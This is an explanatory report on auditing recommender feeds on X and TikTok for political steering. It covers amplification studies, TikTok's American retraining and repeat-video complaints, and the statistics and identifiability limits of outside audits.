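Between April and August 2020, the main party of the right had significantly higher amplification than the main party of the left in six of seven countries, and Germany showed no significant difference. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

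Yet when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, they found no link between party and amplification. Parties can differ in amplification even when their politicians don't, if the audiences of one party's politicians overlap more. In an invented example, two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 different people in chronological feeds and 200 in ranked ones. If Party X's politicians reach different people in ranked feeds, the party's audience doubles from 200 to 400. If 100 people see both of Party Y's politicians, its audience rises only to 300. Amplification is then 100% for all four politicians and for Party X, but 50% for Party Y.

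The researchers could not identify the cause of the difference between parties, but they suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. Their experiment probably understated the effect of ranking, because people in the chronological group still saw tweets that others had found in ranked feeds and shared. The feed tilted right under earlier owners, so such a tilt can arise without Musk's politics. The tilt of 2023 may have had a different cause, because the system had changed a good deal by then.

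Gauthier and colleagues collected their data about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump in July 2024, so their results can't show whether X adjusted its ranking for the 2024 campaign. X has also revised the feed's weights since then, which makes the results a poor guide to the current feed.

### Reordering a feed from outside

Switching to a chronological feed changes too many things at once to show which of them affects people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a way to change just one. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for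 political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension then rearranged the feed, which caused a delay of about three seconds when a user first opened it.

After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds stayed in X's order. A week later, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants said they noticed no change,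 so they were probably not just giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Hiding the flagged posts did not measurably reduce how often people used X or how much they liked and reposted. Flagged posts also got no more engagement than other political posts, which complicates the idea that platforms promote hostility because it increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues still think that ranking by engagement probably amplifies flagged posts, because political posts in general get more engagement than non-political ones.

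The method lets outsiders test a ranking rule on real users without a company's permission. Researchers could, for example, restore news outlets in a For You feed to the share they have in the chronological feed and change nothing else. If opinions then shifted less than they did in 2023, the loss of news would partly explain the 2023 shift. For another group, they could remove only the extra conservative posts.

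The extension works only in a desktop browser and can rearrange only the posts X has already sent, so Piccardi and colleagues had to take any flagged posts they added from other participants' feeds. The researchers also wrote the rule they tested, so even a large effect on opinion would not show that X's own scoring rule contains anything like it.

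## Retraining a recommender for one country

A platform can change the feeds of a whole country, far more people than the thousand volunteers whose feeds researchers can rearrange with a browser extension. In January 2026, the new owners of TikTok's American business promised to retrain its recommender on American data. Retraining could change the political content of people's feeds even if nobody involved considered politics.

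### Three ways to tune a system locally

Localised tuning means training or adjusting a recommender separately for one country or region. A company can train the prediction model only on the behaviour of people in that country, which changes the probabilities in the scoring formula but not the weights. It can keep the model and give the country its own weights, or multiply the scores of chosen posts, for example to promote local creators. It can also apply local moderation rules, which determine what may appear in the feed. A platform might remove a video of a swastika in Germany, where displaying one is usually a crime, and leave it up in the United States.

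Any of these methods could make political videos rarer in one country, and someone who sees only the feed can't tell which one did.

Storing data in a country is different from tuning a recommender for that country. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, discussing TikTok's earlier efforts to keep Americans' data in the United States, points out that moving the data does not change who controls the system that produces it.

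### How new training data can change political exposure

In an invented example, a system ranks videos only by the predicted chance that a viewer will watch to the end. Half of its training records come from the home country and half from abroad. For simplicity, its prediction for a given video is the same for every viewer.

| Video | Home viewers who finish it | Foreign viewers who finish it | Prediction from all records | Prediction from home records |
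|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Party X | 36% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Party Y | 36% | 26% | 31% | 36% |

When the model learns from everyone, it ranks Party Y's video first for home users, the cooking video second and Party X's video last. When it learns only from home users, the two parties' videos tie for first, ahead of the cooking video. Home users then see more politics, and Party X gains more than Party Y because data from foreign viewers had lowered the model's prediction for its video. The company has not changed any weight in the objective or written a rule about politics.

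Whether the retraining steered the feed towards Party X depends on the baseline. Party X has gained compared with last month's feed. But if the baseline is how viewers in the country react, the retraining removed an earlier tilt towards Party Y.

The effect would probably be smaller in a real system. A model that already uses each viewer's country and history can learn that Americans finish videos that foreigners skip, so dropping the foreign records may change little. Dropping them matters most where the model has little other data, as with new users, new videos and obscure subjects. Retraining can also make some predictions worse. An American who loves Brazilian football may get poorer recommendations from a model that no longer trains on Brazilians' viewing.

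National data also reflect the old ranking, because people can only react to videos they have seen. If the old system rarely showed Americans videos about Tibet, it will have few records of Americans watching them, and a model trained on those records may keep ranking such videos low.

Retraining can also involve political choices. Engineers decide how many months of records to use and whether heavy users count for more. Someone who wanted to help a party could pick training data from a period when its videos were doing unusually well. That would be deliberate steering, even though the scoring formula would stay the same.

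### TikTok's American joint venture

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a new company formed to comply with the 2024 law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business. The private equity firm Silver Lake, the cloud computing company Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. The remaining 35.1% belongs to other investors, including Michael Dell's investment firm and an affiliate of the trading company Susquehanna. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven seats on the board.

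The venture said it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data. It also took charge of moderation policy for American users, so it can tune the feed through both eligibility rules and the model. The announcement did not mention the weights, though "update" could easily cover them.

Oracle stores the algorithm in its American cloud and helps to review the source code. Lin, in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, says that Oracle will also do the retraining, but according to the announcement the venture will do it. In 2026 Oracle became a part-owner of the business it inspects, but its inspections began before the venture existed. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that Oracle had begun vetting TikTok's recommendation and moderation models that August, as part of a programme called Project Texas.

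Besides its shares, ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Legis1. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls, runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States and handles the connections between the American service and the rest of TikTok. Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looked a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

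### Fear of Beijing and fear of the White House

Some critics worry that the deal changed too little. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned that ByteDance remains subject to Chinese security law and urged Congress to find out what the licence allows (FDD, 2026). In *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cautioned that the licence might forbid the venture from removing controls that ByteDance had built to satisfy Chinese censors, and that any bias might be so deeply embedded in the algorithm that retraining would not remove it.

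How much retraining would help depends on where such a bias is. If it is in the model's predictions, new data might weaken it, though the Tibet example shows why some of it could survive. If it is a line of code that lowers the score of certain videos, retraining would not affect it, and someone would have to find and delete the line.

Manipulation could be hard to find. In a letter to the venture, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cited an official's estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. He also described a hypothetical case in which ByteDance hides a manipulative change in an urgent security patch, forcing the venture to choose between releasing the patch immediately and checking it properly.

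Other critics worry that the new owners will change too much. Oracle's co-founder and chairman, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump, who approved the deal. In NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, the Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander says the law effectively let the president select the owners, so TikTok will have to show that it isn't biased in the president's favour. Chander suggests it could welcome academic researchers and hire respected liberals.

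An audit that found no change after January 2026 would therefore reassure only the second group of critics. If ByteDance had tilted the feed before the sale, an unchanged feed would still be tilted. To address the first group's fear, an auditor would need to compare the feed with something other than earlier versions of itself.

### Whether the retraining has happened

There is little evidence on timing, and most of it comes from the company. In February 2026, a TikTok spokeswoman told NPR that the algorithm had not changed since the new investors took over. On 6 March, the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. If both statements were accurate, the work began, or at least reached the live system, after the February statement.

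At the end of May, Markey complained that the venture had released no timetable or status update. He asked which models it would retrain, what data it would use and when the retrained models would go live, and requested answers by 18 June. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would keep supplying and overseeing it. If ByteDance keeps supplying new versions, an audit would have to account for repeated changes to the feed instead of a single one.

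The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion dated 16 July, states in its summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. But the analysis relies on the general counsel's March letter, which described work in progress, and cites no inspection of the system. The department also reasoned that, because of the retraining, it would be inaccurate to attribute the app's current code to ByteDance. This is doubtful, since engineers can retrain a model on new data without changing any of ByteDance's code.

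People suing to overturn the deal describe a much less independent system. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 30 March, two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former employee allege that the American and global businesses still share machine-learning models, software and staff. The former employee may know this first-hand, but he lost his job and says the sale reduced the value of his ByteDance stock. The petitioners also note that Apple's app store gives TikTok the same identification number in the United States as in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. This shows that the app is the same, but it is weak evidence about the feed, because a company can run different ranking models on its servers for users of one app.

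In October, the venture outlined its preparations for the midterm elections and said that no line of code reaches Americans without a security review (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*). Such a review might catch a political rule written into the code, but it would not show what a model had learned from new data.

By early December 2026, the venture had said that retraining was under way, but there seems to be no public date for when a retrained model began ranking American feeds, and no outside confirmation that one has.

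### The keyword study of January 2026

Within days of the takeover, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos about raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven colleagues examined these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*.

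The researchers collected public videos with chosen keywords in the description or metadata, more than 100,000 according to NPR. Some keywords concerned the subjects allegedly censored, such as "ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good", the name of a woman killed by an ICE agent that month. Others concerned politics more generally ("trump" and "epstein") or non-political subjects ("recipe" and "oscar"). They then charted how many videos people posted on each subject between 1 and 29 January, and how many views those videos received.

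Posts on every subject fell to almost zero on 25 January, at the same time as a data-centre outage. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Views also plunged for both political and non-political subjects, then began to rebound. The recipe and Oscar videos make the study persuasive, because someone suppressing criticism of ICE would have had no reason to suppress recipes on the same morning.

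Guinaudeau and colleagues found no evidence of widespread political censorship on TikTok, but said they could not rule out a change to the recommender. TikTok could have hidden small numbers of posts without disturbing the overall trend. It could also have suppressed videos attacking Trump and promoted videos praising him without the study detecting it, because a search for "trump" counts both.

Counts of posts and views are only indirect evidence of what appeared in people's feeds. Suppose videos about ICE get 120 million of TikTok's 1,000 million views one day and 90 million of 750 million the next. Views of ICE videos have fallen by a quarter, but their share of all views is still 12%. Views can also come from searches, shared links and creators' profiles, where the For You ranking plays no part. A public view count combines viewers in all countries, so viewers elsewhere can mask a change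 in what Americans see.

The study also covers only a week after the takeover, with an outage in the middle. The company said in February that it had not yet altered the algorithm. The study is good evidence against the claim that the new owners immediately shut down political content, but it does not test the retraining, which had probably not reached users.

Guinaudeau told NPR that researchers could see a massive change, such as all political content disappearing, but that subtle changes to the feed were "nearly impossible" to detect without better data.

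### Comparing the change with other countries

A better test would record feeds in the United States and in a country where TikTok had not retrained the system, before and after the change. Suppose that political content falls from 12% to 8% of the feed in the United States and from 11% to 10% in Canada. The change specific to the United States is:

(8 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −4 + 1 = −3 percentage points

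Subtracting the Canadian change from the American one removes the effect of whatever influenced both countries, such as a quiet month for news or a global update to the app. An auditor who looked only at American feeds would have attributed the whole four-point change to retraining.

The calculation assumes that, without the retraining, political content would have changed by as much in the United States as it did in Canada. That would have been a bad assumption in autumn 2026, because the United States had midterm elections that November. If the campaign added three points to American feeds while retraining removed three, the comparison would show no effect. Researchers can check whether political content usually changed by similar amounts in both countries over several earlier periods, but a match in calm months is weak evidence that the assumption holds during a campaign.

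The retraining may also affect Canadian feeds, since Canadians watch American videos. If American creators post less about politics because the retrained system shows it to fewer people, Canadian feeds will contain less politics too. If this caused the whole one-point fall in Canada, the real effect on American feeds would be −4 and the test would understate it. Using several comparison countries would help, especially ones where people watch fewer American videos.

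TikTok may also change in some of those countries. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok that it needed to change how the For You page works to protect users' mental health (Holt, 2026, *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*). If TikTok complies, France and Germany will be poor comparisons from then on. Comparing American states would not help either, because a nationwide retraining would affect them all.

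To study partisan steering rather than just the amount of politics, auditors would need to measure each party's share of the recommended videos. Test accounts in Canada can also watch Democratic and Republican videos, so researchers could seed accounts in Detroit and in Windsor, across the river in Ontario, with the same American partisan channels and have them scroll the same way. If the Republican share then rose in Detroit but not in Windsor, a difference in the supply of American videos would be a less likely explanation. However, a Canadian who follows American politics is unusual, and the recommender may treat such an account differently.

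Even within the United States, TikTok users may not all get the same recommender. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*, from Senator Blackburn's office, cites reports that TikTok ran a recommender experiment on 15 million American users, under a tenth of its American audience. A handful of test accounts could land in such an experiment by chance, and their feeds would differ from other users' feeds for reasons unrelated to the retraining.

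### How many videos the test needs

Small changes require very large samples. For a simple before-and-after comparison, the number of videos needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the political shares before and after. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 10% to 9%, the formula gives:

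n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) / 0.0001 ≈ 13,500

A fall from 12% to 8% needs fewer than 900 videos per period, so researchers could detect a large change with a modest study.

These figures treat every video as an independent observation, but videos shown to the same account are correlated. If an account gets one political video, the system has probably inferred some interest in politics and will send more. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of videos per account and ρ is the correlation between videos in the same account. With 300 videos per account and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 4, so the test needs about 54,000 videos from 180 accounts in each period. At this correlation, one account can provide no more information than 100 independent videos, however long it scrolls, so using fewer accounts for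 longer helps only up to a point.

Adding Canada raises the required number of videos again, because the Canadian figures also vary by chance. To detect a one-percentage-point difference between the two countries' changes, with political shares near 10%, researchers would need about 110,000 related videos per country in each period, or 440,000 in total. The audit of TikTok before the 2024 election collected about two thirds of that total in six months.

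Researchers would also need to compare accounts of the same age, because political videos in that audit became less common as accounts kept scrolling. Starting new accounts in each period would keep them from mistaking this decline for an effect of the retraining.

### Records from before the change

All of this requires records from before the retraining, and a test account opened now can't show what TikTok would have recommended in January. Real users may be able to supply some of those records. Guinaudeau and colleagues invited readers to donate their personal TikTok data. If American users can obtain viewing histories as complete as those TikTok gave Mosnar and colleagues, and the histories cover the period before the retraining, researchers could reconstruct some of the old feeds, though volunteers' interests will have changed in the meantime.

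The period before January 2026 is also an imperfect baseline. TikTok testified to Maryland's legislature that it had created its US Data Security unit in May 2022, and that the unit controlled access to the recommendation systems in Oracle's cloud. Comparing TikTok before and after January 2026 therefore measures a change of owners and whatever followed, not a switch from a system run entirely from China to one run entirely from America.

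If the retraining date is not published, auditors could search the records for a sudden break, but they would have to correct for the number of dates they test. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 26 independent weekly tests have a 74% chance of finding at least one break where nothing happened. If the venture introduced the new model gradually, there may be no sudden break to find.

In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared the views, reposts and likes that Elon Musk's posts received on X before the 2024 US election with those of other prominent accounts. Engagement with Musk's posts jumped around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. Engagement rose for the other accounts too, but by less on all three measures. Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but not more reposts or likes.

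The comparison accounts make it unlikely that a general rise in the use of X explains Musk's gain. But a gunman shot Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on 13 July, and Musk endorsed Trump within hours. The endorsement was major news, so people had good reason to seek out Musk's posts in particular. The extra views for Republican accounts are harder to explain by enthusiasm alone, since keener readers would presumably have liked and reposted more as well. X may have shown those posts to more people, or more people who disagreed with them may have sought them out. Public view counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

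## Repeated videos and what they can show

In late December 2025, a few weeks before TikTok's American business changed hands, users began to complain that the app kept showing them videos they had already watched. Some suspected that the coming sale was the cause. Showing a user the same item again is called re-serving, and it is unusually easy to notice because people recognise videos they liked. But a political motive is only one of several possible causes, which also include ordinary faults.

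### How a feed avoids repeats

TikTok (2020) said in a public guide to the For You feed that it does not recommend "content you've already seen before", and TikTok (2023) repeated the sentence. Grover and Wang, two product executives at the company, wrote more cautiously that "we try to avoid" such repeats.

X similarly filters out posts the user has already seen. According to Mintlify, a documentation site that reproduces X's code, the app on the user's phone records which posts it has displayed and sends this record to X. Another filter removes posts that X's servers have already sent during the same session.

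Part of the record is a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set of items. As *Getting deep recommenders fit* (2017) explains, each item switches a few positions in a long row of zeros to one. To check a post, the system looks up that post's positions. If any is still zero, the post is not in the record. If all are one, it probably is, although other posts may have switched on the same positions by chance, which in practice happens less than 1% of the time.

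A Bloom filter can mistakenly hide posts that the user has not seen, but it never lets through a post that is in the record, so repeats occur when the record is missing or incomplete. If the record arrives empty, X's filter finds no matches and keeps every post. X also removes posts above a certain age, which would limit the repeats. The TikTok videos that people complained about were often months old, so TikTok either had no strict age limit or was not applying one.

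A system can also discourage repeats without banning them. *Behavioral On-Line Advertising* (2011) describes a method for web banners that multiplies an item's score by a factor that falls each time the user sees the item and then gradually recovers:

f = Πᵢ [1 − α × (½)^((t − tᵢ)/h)]

Here t is the present time, tᵢ is the time of each earlier showing, α is the size of the initial penalty, and h is how long the penalty takes to halve. Π multiplies together the terms for all the earlier showings. Suppose α is 0.9 and the user saw the item once, 60 days ago. The item keeps 36% of its score if h is 120 days, but 78% if h is 30 days. If TikTok used a similar method, an engineer who shortened h for reasons unrelated to politics could bring back many old favourites overnight in every country.

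### How common repeats are on Kuaishou

A feed may contain some repeats even when nothing has gone wrong. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed viewing records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. On average, people had already seen 2.6% of the videos they watched. People in the sample watched an average of 7,417 videos in a month, which implies roughly 190 repeats each, or about six a day. At that rate, many people could truthfully complain about repeats on a day when nothing had changed.

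The figure is only a rough guide to what is normal on TikTok. The sample is 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video as unwanted. The records start on 8 April 2022, so a video that someone first saw in March counts as new, and the true share of repeats was probably higher. The data come from 15 parts of Kuaishou's service, including a screen where users pick videos from thumbnails (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*), so some of the repeats may be videos that people chose to watch again.

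For almost all the repeated videos, people watched for an average of 2.71 seconds the first time and 10.48 seconds the second time. This increase does not establish that repeats hold attention. Three quarters of the first viewings lasted less than 1.4 seconds, so many people had barely seen the video before, and their watch time could hardly fall the second time. A recommender also has to choose between a repeat and a new video, and De Toni and colleagues do not compare the two.

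Other Kuaishou data suggest that repetition can put people off. *CIRS* (2022) followed 7,176 users for a week in August 2020 and found that their satisfaction with a video fell as the system recommended more videos like it. The researchers judged satisfaction by how much of the video people watched and how long they spent in its comments. People would presumably tire of identical videos at least as quickly as similar ones.

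### Six explanations for a surge

A platform may lose its viewing records but keep its information about what each user likes. X's code, for example, loads the two separately. Users would then see videos they had already seen but that still suited their tastes. If the platform lost access to both, it might have to treat a long-standing user as a new one. TikTok's 2020 guide says that new users who choose no interests start with a general feed of popular videos.

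When the servers that rank videos are down, a service may send everyone the same stored list. Many users would then see the same few videos repeatedly until ranking resumed. There is no public confirmation that TikTok keeps such a fallback feed.

The candidate pool may also shrink. If someone watches 250 videos a day and a fault leaves only 100 suitable new ones, the app has to show repeats, show unsuitable videos or stop showing videos.

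Retraining could cause repeats if engineers wanted to test a new model on videos to which they already knew a user's reaction. This seems unlikely, because they can run that test on stored records. It is more plausible that retraining causes repeats by accident. Sun (2025) points out in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* that a user already knows far fewer items than there are new ones, so it is much easier to pick a good recommendation from the known items. If engineers do not test known and new items separately, a model can appear accurate mainly because it recommends things people have already chosen.

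A recommender might also learn from viewing times like Kuaishou's that repeats hold attention, even if the comparison is misleading.

Finally, someone may repeat content deliberately, though not necessarily for political reasons. De Toni and colleagues propose replacing videos a user might not want with ones the user has already watched and not reported. They acknowledge that this could expose people to the same content repeatedly and increase polarisation. A company that wanted to promote a message could exempt certain videos from its filter against repeats.

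| Explanation | Who would see repeats | When | Age of the repeats | Would politics be over-represented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost viewing records | Users whose records were lost | From the loss until the records build up again | Any age the system allows | Only if the user's best-scoring old videos were unusually political |
| Stored fallback feed | Everyone served by the failed servers | During the outage | Same few videos for many users, of any age | Only if the stored list was unusually political |
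| Smaller candidate pool | Heavy users first | While uploads or retrieval are failing | Mixed, with few new videos | Only if political videos were more likely to stay in the pool |
| Retraining that retests known items | Users of the new model | During testing or after launch | Within the period of the training records | Not unless engineers chose political items |
| System has learned that repeats hold attention | Mostly people who rewatch videos | Gradually, or from the start of a test | Often old favourites | If people rewatch political videos more |
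| Deliberate repetition | Whoever the rule targets | From the date of the rule | Depends on the chosen videos | Yes, if the choice was political |

### The TikTok complaints, by date

On a Sunday night in late December, TikTok users reported seeing videos from weeks or months earlier, including some they had already liked, according to Blavity (2025). Others said they saw mostly sponsored posts and videos from TikTok's shop. The Star's *Social media users says app glitch has them seeing the same videos* reports that the journalist Aaron Parnas, who had the same problem, suggested it might be linked to the recently signed deal for the American joint venture.

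By mid-January, the complaints were coming from Europe as well as the United States. El.kz's *TikTok users report surge in repeated, old videos* (2026), relaying a 16 January report by the news agency Anadolu, quoted a user who recognised one video in every three and was seeing Halloween videos again. According to El.kz, TikTok said that the repeats might be linked to routine testing of its algorithm, and that the system sometimes brings back videos users have liked because they may want to watch them again.

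The ownership change followed on 22 January. That weekend, a winter storm cut power at an Oracle data centre, affecting tens of thousands of the servers that run TikTok in the United States, according to a company statement in PetaPixel's *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *TikTok US Blames Power Outage for Glitches After Landmark Deal* (2026) reported that the problems emerged on Sunday 25 January and that user reports of them had begun to decline by Monday evening. PetaPixel reported on 2 February that the company had restored the service.

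Some of the repeats during the outage were of a different kind. Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) reports that many users saw generic videos and some saw the same few repeatedly. YPulse (2026) mentions a sea lion that kept reappearing. In The Express Tribune's *TikTok users report disrupted For You Pages after platform outage* (2026), one user compared the feed to a new account's, while others were still seeing videos they had liked months before. Engadget noted that the company's early statements covered view counts and loading times but did not directly address the feed. A later company statement said the outage had also affected how users discover content.

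Political accusations that week were mostly about missing content rather than repeated videos. Michigan Public (2026) reported that some users could not send the name "Epstein" in direct messages, which TikTok said it was investigating. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, began a review after his office said it had confirmed instances in which content critical of Trump was suppressed. The Standard's *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* reports that the joint venture denied censorship and attributed the problems to technical faults.

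### What the dates and places rule out

The December complaints came before both the completed sale and the outage, so neither can have caused them. Preparations for the sale could have caused them, for example if engineers lost viewing records while moving American data. But losing American records would not easily explain repeats in Europe. Retraining the system for the United States would not easily explain those either, and TikTok said in February that the retraining had not yet changed the algorithm. Sportskeeda had also described a similar worldwide glitch in an earlier year, before the deal.

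A change to TikTok's worldwide system fits the complaints up to mid-January better. The change could have been a bug in the filter, a shorter penalty for repeats or, as the company suggested, a test that brought back liked videos. The company's explanation fits what many users described but conflicts with TikTok's published rule against repeats. As reported, it also did not include the test's dates, locations or number of participants.

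The evidence from Europe is weak because it consists of users' posts and nobody counted the repeats. If TikTok normally shows people about as many repeats as Kuaishou does, Europeans would have had real examples to post once the American complaints spread.

The generic feeds of 25 January suggest a fallback feed or lost access to users' histories, and an outage could cause either. The return of liked videos looks more like the December problem, which may have continued through the outage.

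The dates and places of the repeats do not show whether someone chose which videos were repeated. A worldwide bug could have caused the repeats while a separate rule made political videos more likely to be repeated. To test for that, an auditor would have to look at the content of the repeated videos, and there seems to be no published count of how many were political.

### Testing whether repetition is political

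Suppose an account sees 1,000 different videos, of which 100 are political, and then sees 40 repeats. If four of the repeats are political, politics makes up 10% of first showings and 10% of repeats, so repetition is politically even. If ten are political, politics makes up 25% of repeats. The system has then repeated political videos three times as often as other videos:

(10 / 100) ÷ (30 / 900) = 3

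If each repeat were an independent draw, chance would produce ten or more political repeats in about one in 200 such tests. The difference needs explaining, but a political rule may not be the cause. Perhaps the user liked 40 of the 100 political videos and 120 of the 900 others, and the system repeats one in four liked videos, whatever their subject. It would then repeat 10 political videos and 30 others, so the political share of repeats would be the same 25%.

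An auditor should therefore also compare the repeats with the videos the user had liked. In this example, political videos make up 25% of both, so a general preference for repeating liked videos explains the whole difference. If political videos made up only 10% of liked videos, that preference would explain none of the difference, and the auditor would have to check other signals, such as how long the user had watched. An auditor who suspects partisan steering should compare each party's share of first showings, liked videos and repeats in the same way.

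The effect on the whole feed depends on how common repeats are. With 40 repeats, of which ten are political, the political share of all showings rises only from 10% to 10.6%. If one video in three were a repeat, as one user claimed, and 25% of the repeats were political, the political share would rise to 15%.

Test accounts could help establish the cause. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* introduced a way to clone TikTok test accounts so that several share the same initial history. Researchers could use one clone to like the political videos in its feed and another to like the cooking videos, then see which videos TikTok showed each account again. If liked videos returned regardless of subject, TikTok's explanation would become more credible. Many of the videos in the complaints were months old, so researchers might have to keep the accounts running that long, but TikTok often bans test accounts.

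### Counting showings, videos and accounts

Auditors who count each video only once can miss steering through repetition. Suppose a feed contains five videos for Party X and five for Party Y, but shows each Party X video four times and each Party Y video once. Counting each video once gives an even split, although Party X receives 20 of the 25 showings, or 80%.

Counting showings is not enough if the auditor pools all the accounts. In one invented audit, ten accounts each see the same 100 videos once. In another, each account sees ten videos ten times, and no two accounts share a video. Both audits record 1,000 showings of 100 distinct videos. There is no re-serving in the first, while 90% of the showings in the second are repeats. Auditors can tell these cases apart by calculating the share of repeats for each account separately:

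share of repeats = (showings − distinct videos) / showings

The audit of TikTok before the 2024 election recorded many more recommendations than distinct videos. This difference does not measure how often TikTok repeated videos to the same account, because one popular video may have reached many accounts.

A recommender can increase exposure to a message by showing a video to many accounts or by showing it repeatedly to the same account. Huszár and colleagues measured politicians' reach on Twitter by counting people who saw at least one tweet, which would miss repeated exposure. Repetition can also affect which new videos a user sees next, since Mosnar and colleagues found that repeated watching strengthens personalisation. If a bug brings back a user's old political favourites and the user watches them again, the feed may stay more political after engineers fix the bug.

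The viewing histories that TikTok gives users on request would show this better than screenshots of a sea lion. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), they include the date and time of each viewing, typically for the last six months. An auditor can use them to count each person's repeats, but a video that the user first saw before the file begins will look new, and one that the user reopened from a friend's message may look as though the feed had served it again. A file requested in December 2026 would typically go back only to June, so the best remaining evidence of last winter's repeats is probably in files that people downloaded in the first half of the year.

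## Whether feeds alone can reveal the objective

Even a complete viewing history, with every repeat in it, leaves out the score that the system gave each video. The main audits of TikTok and X ran into this problem. The researchers measured a skew but could not tell whether a political rule or ordinary predictions had produced it. A sceptic might argue that no number of feeds could have told them:

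1. A feed shows which posts the system chose, but not how it scored them.
2. Outsiders cannot see the platform's predictions or its candidate pool.
3. Many different objectives would have led to the same choices.
4. Feeds therefore cannot show which objective the system has.

An objective is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the available data. Feeds alone can't identify a recommender's objective in this sense, because some other formula will always fit the same feeds. But an auditor looking for political steering doesn't need the whole formula. It may be enough to know whether the formula contains a political term, and feeds can sometimes help with that.

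### Two rules behind one feed

In an invented example, a platform uses one of two scoring rules. Both give a like a weight of 1. Rule A gives a reply a weight of 10, while Rule B gives a reply a weight of 5 and adds 0.15 to the score of every post that favours Party R.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score under Rule A | Score under Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party R, first post | 5% | 4% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
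| Party D | 5% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Party R, second post | 5% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Someone who sees Party R's first post above Party D's post cannot tell whether the platform uses Rule A or Rule B, because both rules produce that order and the same score gap of 0.30. Rule A gives replies 5 more points of weight than Rule B does, and Party R's post is 3 percentage points more likely to get a reply, so the extra weight adds 0.15 (5 × 0.03) to the gap. Rule B instead adds 0.15 for party.

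Party R's second post has the same predicted likes and replies as Party D's post. Rule A scores the two posts equally, while Rule B still scores Party R's post 0.15 higher. If the platform breaks ties at random, an auditor who collected 20 such pairs would see Party R's post first about 10 times under Rule A and all 20 times under Rule B.

Matched posts can therefore distinguish between rules that ordinary feeds cannot, but ordinary feeds may contain very few such posts. If Party R's posts nearly always draw more replies than Party D's, the two rules will agree on nearly every pair, and an auditor could record millions of feeds without learning which rule was in use.

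### What the order of posts reveals

The order of two posts in a feed shows which scored higher, even though the scores are hidden, and this limits what the formula can be. Suppose for now that the auditor knows the platform's predictions. Let w be the weight on a reply and b the bonus for Party R, with the weight on a like fixed at 1. Every post below has a 5% chance of a like, so likes don't affect the order.

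| Reply chance, Party R's post | Reply chance, Party D's post | Shown first | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | Party R | b > −0.03w |
| 1% | 3% | Party R | b > 0.02w |
| 1% | 5% | Party D | b < 0.04w |

The first pair is compatible with no bonus for Party R. If replies raise a post's score, the second pair rules that out, because Party R's post came first despite being less likely to get a reply. The third pair limits how large the bonus can be. Together, the pairs show that being on Party R's side raises a post's score as much as an extra 2 to 4 percentage points in the chance of a reply. The true figure under Rule B is 3.

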